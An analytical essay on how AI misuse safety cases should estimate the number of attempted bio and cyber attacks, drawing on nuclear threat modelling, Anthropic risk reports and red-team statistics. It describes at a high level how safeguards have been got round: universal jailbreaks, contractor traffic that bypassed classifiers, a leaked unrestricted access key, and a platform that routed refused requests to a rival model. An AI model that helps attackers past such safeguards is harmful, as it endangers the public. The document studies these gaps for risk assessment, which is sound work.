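Although attacks were frequent, there was little good data on how often they occurred. Criminals do not publish how many campaigns they run, and their failures leave few public records. Victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation, and they can report only the attacks they notice. Sources often gave very different values for the same statistic.

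These three studies also define an attempt differently. Suppose that in one year 1,000 novices each spend more than two weeks planning an attack, ten of them have the necessary skills, and two launch one. Clymer and colleagues would count 1,000 attempts. Righetti would count ten, because that model estimates how many capable people try. Murray and colleagues would count two, because in their models a failure to prepare can reduce the number of attempts instead of the chance of success. Each count must be paired with a probability of success that uses the same definition of an attempt. Multiplying the first count by the success rate of launched attacks would overstate the risk by a factor of 500.

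### Computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), another study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates the danger from worms that destroy data or make it unusable. It estimates that the two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017. Its model combines attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage that would follow.

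There is more historical evidence about people's willingness to launch cyberattacks than about their willingness to attack nuclear plants. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years. In April 2017 somebody leaked powerful hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya.

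This suggests that attacks have been rare more because people lacked the ability than because they lacked the interest. The record for reactors fits either explanation. Even for worms the inference is limited, because a hacker who would release a worm as a nuisance might not want to destroy millions of people's data.

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering in each round. They asked respondents to suppose that AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop similarly powerful tools within three months, and that anyone could download the AI and use it without safeguards. Under these conditions, the median estimated probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

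The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed strongly about its causes, especially how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-tier attackers are. Several thought that safeguards on AI systems would mainly hinder less skilled attackers, so people who agree on the total risk could still disagree about how much safeguards would reduce it.

The survey ended in January 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level of ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Later that year, the AI company Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. Halstead and Righetti now think both forecasts look too late. They find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would already meet their definition if people could download it without safeguards.

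### Safeguards without an attack frequency

According to Murray and colleagues, the typical AI company's safety framework sets a capability threshold in advance and requires certain safeguards for any model that reaches it. The developer has to measure what the model can do but does not have to estimate how many people will misuse it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the company's rules for handling severe risks, including its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. This threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The developer of such a model should make a strong argument that using it will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely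 to cause catastrophic harm.

For example, in one of the tests behind Anthropic's decisions, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent, or about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the threshold for stronger safeguards, but it applied them to Opus 4 anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. People using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as much as the internet group, and Anthropic kept only basic safeguards on that model.

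Nobody had to forecast the number of attackers to make these decisions. The standard also concerns a change in likelihood, so the developer does not need to know how likely an attack was to begin with. But doubling the likelihood of an attack that people attempt every year is much worse than doubling the likelihood of one they attempt once a century.

Murray and colleagues object that a developer that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce that risk, or show that the safeguards are sufficient. Defenders of capability thresholds can reply, as defenders of P_E do, that a developer can at least test a model's abilities and safeguards before releasing it.

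Choosing a threshold still involves a judgement about who might attack, much as choosing a design basis threat does. A threshold for people with science degrees reflects a belief that some of them might try. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed review of Anthropic's next risk report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He notes that Anthropic recently narrowed its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon to models that could substitute for scarce human experts. He considers such substitution a reasonable main concern, but worries about the methods the narrower threshold leaves out.

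Other developers also rely on measured abilities. Righetti reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind test whether their models help people with virology tasks, and that OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. Halstead and Righetti add that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have committed to reducing catastrophic cyber risks from their models. They wrote their study partly because there were few published models of how much harm such abilities would cause.

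### What "very low" meant in February 2026

A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but needs further support to claim that the remaining risk is low. In February, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It gave different reasons for its weaker and stronger models.

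For the weaker models, such as Sonnet 4, Anthropic argued that their abilities were too limited to give attackers much help, even with full access. If the help is small enough, the argument requires no estimate of P_A or P_E, as with a reactor that could not release much radiation.

For the stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on safeguards. The most important were classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic expected a novice to need months and dozens of questions to make a biological weapon. A jailbreak would therefore have to keep working for weeks without making the answers much worse. Since May 2025 the company had not learned of any publicly known jailbreak that worked across the whole subject. It was paying up to $45,000 for reports of new ones, and more than 100 people a month were looking for them.

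Anthropic also acknowledged weaknesses in this argument. Fixing the jailbreaks that testers reported privately had taken longer than it hoped. It was less confident in its safeguards if an attacker could get most of the help needed from a short conversation. It considered other routes, such as stealing the model or misusing a trusted customer's account, and judged them unlikely.

The number of attackers plays only a small part in this reasoning. Anthropic notes that chemical and biological attacks have been rare, and argues that the expected harm would be substantial even with few attempts. It cites Righetti's study as evidence that AI could make such attacks more likely, but gives no attack rate of its own. It promises to reconsider its argument if the number of potential attackers changes significantly.

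A rating of "very low" still depends on the number of attempts. Safeguards that stop 99 attackers in 100 would let through, on average, one attack a century if one capable person tries each year, but ten a year if 1,000 do. Anthropic's evidence about its safeguards could support a low risk per attempt. To call the overall contribution to risk very low, Anthropic also had to believe there are few attackers.

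### Eleven months without filters

In August, Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) made this reasoning harder to defend by disclosing that the company's classifiers had not covered all the traffic they were supposed to. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

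February's rating came during this period. At the time, the largest classifier exemption that Anthropic described for a private company covered up to 10,000 users, and Anthropic checked such customers itself. There were about five times as many contractors. Mowshowitz explains that their traffic had bypassed the classifiers because it was labeled as internal use.

In August, Anthropic rated the biological risk as low but not negligible, up from "very low" in February. The contractor traffic had no strong classifiers, so they cannot explain a low rating for it. If the models gave attackers little help, that would explain the rating only in part, since the classifiers were meant for models that Anthropic could not show to be harmless. The models' training to refuse harmful requests may have offered some protection, but Anthropic had written that widely known jailbreaks could defeat such training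 in most models.

That leaves the vetting of the contractors and the rarity of people who want to make such weapons. At Righetti's highest rate, 0.3 attempts per million people a year, 50,000 people would make about one attempt every 67 years. This is reassuring if contractors resemble everyone else, but less so if someone took the job to gain access to the models. An attacker is unlikely to have planned on a gap that Anthropic seems not to have noticed, but might have discovered it while working there. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is right to worry most about whether there are other mistakes of this kind.

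A second incident in the August report was much smaller. A few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. Anthropic reviewed the records of their use and concluded that the risk was low. The company did not have to estimate how many of them would attempt misuse, because it could read their conversations and look for attempts.

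### Numbers for new kinds of weapon

Anthropic treats weapons that nobody has made before as a separate danger, mainly from well-resourced groups, including states. In February it said, with substantial uncertainty, that this risk was low because its best model could not yet help such groups enough and a catastrophe would require several unlikely events in a row.

In August, Anthropic estimated the probability of those events. By Mowshowitz's account, it gave each potential attacker a 1 to 10 percent chance of making an attempt, and each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. It estimated a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that somebody would use such a weapon, deliberately or by accident, once it existed. The resulting probability of a catastrophe ranged from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 50 per decade.

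Multiplying the three lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each attacker, and multiplying the three highest gives 1 in 500. Both ends of Anthropic's range would therefore be consistent with there being ten potential attackers. The chance of an attempt is as small as the chance that an attempt succeeds, so attackers' reluctance lowers the total as much as scientific difficulty does.

Mowshowitz thinks the figure for attempts is too low, given how many large states have pursued such weapons. He also argues that attackers would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed. Wyss objects to treating P_A as an independent number for the same reason. If better AI raised the chance of success from 10 to 30 percent, and attackers who noticed this became three times as likely to try, the risk would increase ninefold instead of threefold.

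The estimated chance of an attempt also depends on what counts as one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A 1 to 10 percent chance of an attempt is hard to reconcile with that assessment unless most of these programmes do not count as attempts, for instance because they are not trying to make anything more harmful than existing weapons.

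Anthropic's decisions about particular models have continued to depend on what the models can do. In June 2026, it described the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos 5 in a document called a system card. Anthropic wrote there that it treated the model as able to help with known weapons but not as having crossed the threshold for new ones. It released a related model, Claude Fable 5, with almost all questions about biology blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. After the August report, Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1 and said it was somewhat uncertain about its judgement on new weapons.

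Blocking nearly a whole science is a cautious response to a model's abilities, but it also hinders every student and researcher with a harmless question. Judging whether the protection justifies this requires some idea of how many people would misuse the answers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) provides evidence that the number is not zero, listing biological misuse among the activities the company had disrupted since December 2025.

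## Whether an AI misuse safety case could assume the attempt

A developer could leave the number of attempts out of its safety case and make a narrower claim:

If an attacker with stated skills, money and time makes a sustained attempt to cause a stated harm with the system's help, the probability of success is at most q.

This applies the nuclear analyst's conditional risk to AI misuse. The stated attacker replaces the design basis threat, and q replaces 1 − P_E. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues already contains most of what the claim needs. A developer would keep the red-team tests and the estimated chance of success, and drop the expected number of attempts. In that safety case's invented example, attackers using the safeguarded assistant succeeded 1 percent of the time on average, so q would be 1 percent.

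### What red teams can test

The claim doesn't depend on a forecast of how many people want to cause a catastrophe, so a developer cannot make its system look safer by underestimating that number. The developer can also test much of the claim before release. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be more competent on average than the novices it represents, with at least the same resources. Its members should earn large sums for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the company. If this red team fails, most novices probably will too.

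Suppose 300 independent red-team efforts all fail. By the rule used earlier for reactors without attacks, the developer can be 95 percent confident that an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards is below 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent.

That is not yet q, because nobody can ask a red team to make and release a virus. Experts have to estimate the rest. In the earlier example, attackers had a 0.4 percent chance of success without the assistant and a 3 percent chance with an unprotected one. If 1 percent of them get past the safeguards, then:

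q = 0.99 × 0.4% + 0.01 × 3% ≈ 0.43%

Safeguards cannot lower q below 0.4 percent, because some attackers would succeed without the assistant. A developer should therefore report the chance of success with and without its assistant.

The tests also cover only the misuse that somebody thought of, as with P_E. Clymer and colleagues concede that a representative set of harmful requests is hard to write when there are many routes to the harm. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy, or especially close to harmless work, reasoning that people who cannot get help with those will not get it with the others. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

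### When the number of attempts cancels

Let a₀ be the number of attempts per year without the AI system and q₀ their chance of success, and let a₁ and q₁ be the same quantities with it. If a success does the same damage in both cases, then:

Risk with AI ÷ risk without AI = (a₁ ÷ a₀) × (q₁ ÷ q₀)

If AI leaves the number of attempts unchanged, the first fraction is 1 and that number cancels out. In the example, the assistant multiplies the risk by 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, whether people make one attempt a century or a hundred a year. If it also doubles the number of attempts, it multiplies the risk by five. The developer then has to estimate that increase, but still not the total number of attempts.

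The number of attempts never cancels from the amount of added risk. Even if it stays at a, the increase is:

a × (q₁ − q₀) × D

D is the damage per successful attempt. The assistant in the example therefore adds ten times as much expected damage with 100 attempts a year as with 10.

AI companies often assess "marginal risk", which Zhang defines as the degree to which a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. That increase could be measured as a ratio or an absolute amount. A developer that promises not to make attacks much more likely can defend the promise with q₁ ÷ q₀, if its system attracts no new attackers. But if it promises to keep annual deaths or financial losses below a set number, it has to estimate a.

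The proviso is doubtful. Righetti points out that a person who expects to spend a year on a weapon for a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to try than one who expects to spend three months for a 20 percent chance.

### Many attempts on one system

A nuclear plant is a single site that few people will ever attack. Anyone with an internet connection can try to misuse a public AI model, and many people can do so at once. If n attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is:

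1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table shows the result when q is 1 percent. It also shows how low q would have to be to keep the chance of any success at 1 percent, and how many independent tests, all of them failures, a developer would need to demonstrate that:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if q is 1% | q needed to keep that chance at 1% | Failed tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 300 |
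| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 30,000 |

Even with a bound of 1 percent per attempt, the harm can be more likely than not over 100 attempts. The developer must know roughly which row applies to judge whether its red team has done enough.

The calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which would not be true if a universal jailbreak circulated. Someone with no wish to hurt anybody may find one and post it online, where every attacker can use it. Suppose a universal jailbreak circulates in one year out of ten, giving each attempt that year a 10 percent chance of success, and attempts in other years have no chance. The average chance is still 1 percent, so 100 attempts a year still produce an average of one success a year. But the chance of at least one success in a given year falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent, because all the successes come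 in the years with a jailbreak, which have about ten each.

Shared bypasses also make the tests less informative. A red team that made 300 efforts in an ordinary year would fail every time, and the developer would report a q below 1 percent, although the true figure in a bad year is 10 percent. Three hundred failures against the same safeguards in the same month provide little more evidence than one failure about whether a jailbreak will turn up next year.

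Something similar has happened with restrictions on who may use a system. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an online platform through which one operator gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developers also built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. This is a further problem for the conditional claim, because a bound that a developer has tested on its own system does not cover an attacker who takes refused requests to another developer's model.

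A developer that controls access to its model can respond when someone finds a new way around its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay. That developer's claim would have to state how quickly it can close a bypass. The developer of an open-weight model cannot respond this way, because anyone can download and modify the model. Zhang notes that attackers can remove the safeguards from such a model in secret, and that the developer can neither monitor nor recall it. For an open-weight model, q must therefore hold without safeguards, and against techniques invented after the model's release.

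### What counts as an attempt

The definition of an attempt can decide whether AI appears to raise the chance of success at all. Righetti's estimates for people with science degrees show this. Four of the model's six parameters matter here:

- L, the share of graduates who could make the virus in a laboratory, rises from 1 to 11 percent with AI.
- O, the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles such as screening of DNA orders and the police, stays at about 26 percent.
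- R, the share of these capable people who would put in at least a month of effort in a given year, doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per million.
- E, the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic, stays at 20 percent.

Because R covers only capable people, an attempt in this model has the same chance of starting an epidemic, E, with or without AI. A safety case could instead count anyone who is motivated enough to try for a month. If people who lack the ability are as willing to try as those who have it, the 20 million graduates in the model give these results:

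| Who counts | Attempts per year without AI | Attempts per year with AI | Chance of an epidemic per attempt without AI | Chance of an epidemic per attempt with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who tries for a month | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.05% | 0.57% |
| Only those able to succeed | 0.0016 | 0.034 | 20% | 20% |

Under the first definition, AI makes an attempt eleven times as likely to succeed and doubles the number of attempts. Under the second, it leaves the chance of success unchanged and multiplies the number of attempts by 22. Either way, the yearly risk from this group rises 22-fold, from about 0.03 to 0.7 percent. But a developer that assumed the attempt and used the second definition could accurately report that its system does not increase attackers' chance of success.

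A conditional claim about AI should therefore count people who want to cause the harm, whether or not they could do it alone. A nuclear analyst can specify the attackers' abilities in advance because attackers don't gain those abilities from the plant, but they may gain from an AI system the skill that is already included in the definition of an attacker.

A developer's q also depends on how long someone must try to be counted. In Righetti's survey, specialists' median estimate of a science graduate's chance of making the virus without AI was 0.8 percent after three months of effort, 3.5 percent after six months and 7 percent after a year. Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend a month, about a third would continue for three months and only 8 percent for a year. The average for everyone who tries for a month is therefore low mainly because so many of them soon lose interest. A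 developer could lower its q further by counting even more half-hearted attempts. To avoid hiding the risk this way, it can state a separate bound for the most persistent attackers, who accounted for most of the successes in the survey.

### Who would choose the attackers

No public authority appears to have published a design basis threat for AI misuse, so developers choose for themselves which attackers to consider. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Magic, a small American company, described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Google DeepMind referred to "low to medium resourced actors" in its discussion of biological and similar weapons, and Amazon described someone who is not an expert in the subject. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe their attackers. DeepSeek and other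 major developers of open-weight models have mostly published no such description, although they cannot correct a mistake after release.

If two developers both report a q of 1 percent, but one assumes the attacker is a bored student and the other assumes a team of professionals, readers can learn little from the figures about which system is safer.

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels. The levels for money run from under $1,000 to over $10 million and draw on what attackers have spent. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe, nearly all cost less than $50,000, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. The levels for time draw partly on 272 American terrorism cases. A quarter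 of the attackers planned for 20 days or less, and a quarter for at least 286 days.

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone for several months in a shared university laboratory and has less than $1,000. This person already knows the science, so testing whether the AI system can answer textbook questions would miss the danger. Zhang instead suggests testing whether the system helps people with similar training to plan and organise the work.

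Developers would fix such a profile before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial before they see the results, so they could not choose a weaker attacker after a bad result. But the scheme only provides terms for describing a design basis threat. It does not determine which attackers a developer must be able to stop, and Zhang leaves acceptable risk for later work.

Some evidence also suggests that a safety case should not specify the attacker's skill. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score. An attacker's technical sophistication was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28). The attacker with the highest score used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk ones, but had built software that let Claude carry out most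 stages of an attack by itself. A profile that limits the attacker to modest skills could therefore leave out some of the people who gain most from AI. It might be safer to specify the attacker's money, time and tools, and use tests to find out what skill the system adds.

Official work has so far focused on related problems. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of attacker for the theft of AI models, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The second level, for example, is a single professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson (2026)), but it covers the computing centres, not the people who misuse the models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank,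 had responded to a request for information by urging NIST to give guidance on simulating persistent, well-resourced attackers (IAPS (2024)).

Whoever defined an official threat for AI misuse would need intelligence that no single body holds. When the NRC revised its design basis threat, its staff could draw on what intelligence agencies knew about terrorist groups. Those agencies may know who wants a biological weapon, but AI companies see what people ask their models to do, and Anthropic argues that this gives them information governments lack. Two proposals would have government and industry share more of what they know. IAPS's *After Mythos* calls on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American agencies, to pass timely threat information to industry. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI providers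 promptly notify a government agency of security incidents, as operators in nuclear power and aviation do.

An official threat would have the same weaknesses as the nuclear one. Developers would lobby over its details, and attackers just outside its definition would receive less attention. But the company whose product is being assessed would no longer choose which attacker to assume.

### Counting attempts in cybersecurity

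Much more evidence exists about the number of attempted cyberattacks than about attempted biological attacks. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied all date from a single year, March 2025 to March 2026. The account holders' purpose was often clear; about two-thirds, for example, sought help writing malicious software.

That figure doesn't count all attempts, however. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger number of banned ones because they had enough detail to analyse. Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with attackers. Anthropic's September report describes a single reselling operation that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a count of accounts would show too few attackers. It also describes a criminal who used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a count of accounts would attribute that attack to the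 victim whose key was stolen.

It is also unclear what counts as one cyberattack. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal group broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That could count as one successful attempt or 200, and D must match whichever count the safety case uses.

Guru and colleagues rated 33 percent of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 percent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The ratings are also poor inputs for a risk formula. Each one is a sum of separate scores, as in the American government's scale for ranking terrorist targets, so an account can rate highly without any evidence that its holder meant to attack someone. Guru and colleagues chose addition to help investigators notice incomplete signs of danger, and they say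 that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Investigators outside the AI companies have a different blind spot, which is intrusions that nobody has detected. Zhang cites the security firm Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone detected them, and for more than six months in about 12 percent of cases. Any count of recent intrusions is therefore incomplete, and nobody knows how many are never detected.

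A developer can still use such records to estimate a range. Suppose it finds 800 accounts making serious attempts in a year, and believes it detects between one in two and one in fifty. The true number is then between 1,600 and 40,000. This range is wide, but the developer could narrow it and test at least part of the estimate by having red teams misuse the system without telling its investigators, then counting how many of these attempts the investigators catch.

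### Counting attempts in biology

Anthropic's September report includes five biological cases, which the company believes are the first that any private company has published. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. In another, someone spent about an hour using Claude to draft an entire grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. In all five, researchers used Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, and some disguised what they were working on.

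It is unclear whether any of them was an attempt to cause harm. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that they meant harm. The same research could produce a vaccine or a weapon. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their work, as was true of most of the thousands of people in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Depending on how "attempt" is defined, these could include no attempts, five, or a few dozen. Multiplying the 35 by twelve would overstate the yearly total, because most research projects last longer than a month and would be counted repeatedly.

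Anthropic's monitoring has important gaps. Some users reached Claude through services that do not retain their conversations. Anthropic's classifiers did little to hinder the two cases on venoms and toxins, because the company designed them to keep known weapons from novices, not to judge experts' work on new compounds. None of the five cases involves the lone novice considered in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, so they are little help in estimating how often such people try.

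Public records of terrorism are too incomplete to show how often people plan attacks. Righetti notes that American police do not have to report every ideologically motivated plot they stop. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is at least thirty times the rate of publicly listed incidents.

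The case for relying on q is therefore stronger in biology, where the number of attempts, a, is so hard to estimate. But a single success there could also do much more harm, so an error in estimating a would have worse consequences. In cybersecurity, a developer that left out the number of attempts would be ignoring useful evidence.

### If attacks begin to pay

Even an accurate count of past attempts may not predict how many will occur once AI makes attacks worthwhile. Suppose that an attempt at extortion costs a criminal $1,000 in time and equipment, and that a success brings in $50,000. With a 1 percent chance of success, the expected income is $500, so the criminal loses $500 on average. If AI raises the chance to 3 percent, the expected income is $1,500, and the criminal makes an average profit of $500. Tripling the chance of success could therefore increase the number of attempts from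 almost none to as many as there are criminals willing to make them.

Anthropic's report suggests that attacks are becoming easier to carry out. It describes individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would have required several skilled people a year earlier. One group went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Terrorists do not work for profit, but the number of terrorist attacks can also jump. Righetti cites a rise in jihadist attacks in the West from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and warns that publicity about a new kind of weapon could inspire imitators. This does not always happen, since COVID-19 does not seem to have increased the interest of Islamic State or al Qaeda in biological weapons.

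In the criminal case, a defender of the conditional claim can reasonably reply that safeguards also deter attempts. The attack breaks even at a 2 percent chance of success, so keeping q below that level removes the reason to try. A developer that controls q would therefore also control part of a. But this works only if criminals know that they will probably fail and no other company's model gives them a better chance. It is also unlikely to deter someone who would try to start an epidemic even with a very small chance of success.

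The developer can also state in advance how many attempts it would take for its argument to no longer hold, and monitor whether attempts reach that number. In cybersecurity, a surge in banned accounts would give some warning before the total damage grew very large. In biology, the first clear sign that more people are trying might be a successful attack.

### A bound and a range

A safety case could therefore assume the attempt for part of its argument, and make two claims:

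1. An attempt by a defined attacker succeeds with a probability of at most q. The developer has tested this as far as it can, and states how long a shared bypass could last.
2. The number of such attempts a year lies within a stated range, which allows for attempts that the system itself attracts. The developer gives its evidence for the range.

Because q is an upper limit, multiplying it by the top of the range gives an upper limit on the expected number of successes a year. Multiplying it by the bottom gives the limit if attempts are as rare as the range allows. The developer can also divide the number of successes that society will tolerate by q to get the largest acceptable number of attempts. Readers who distrust the developer's range can compare this number, which resembles a break-even frequency, with their own estimate of the number of attempts.

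Righetti's figures show how much can depend on the second claim. The 90 percent range for R among science graduates is a hundredfold wide. If it doubles with AI, and again applies to everyone who wants to try, it implies between 0.12 and 12 attempts a year. Suppose that a regulator will accept one epidemic from this group in 1,000 years (an invented limit). Without safeguards, the AI system in the example gives each attempt a 0.57 percent chance, compared with 0.05 percent when there is no AI:

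| Attempts per year | Highest acceptable q | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.83% | Nothing, since the system meets the limit without safeguards |
| 1.2 | 0.083% | Remove about 94 percent of the help that AI gives attackers |
| 12 | 0.0083% | The impossible, since attackers do better than this without AI |

The regulator could not determine from red-team results which row is correct. But a developer that had reduced q to 0.08 percent could show that its system stays within the limit up to about 1.2 attempts a year, and admit that the plausible range extends to ten times that rate. The regulator would then have to decide openly whether to accept the possibility of exceeding the limit.
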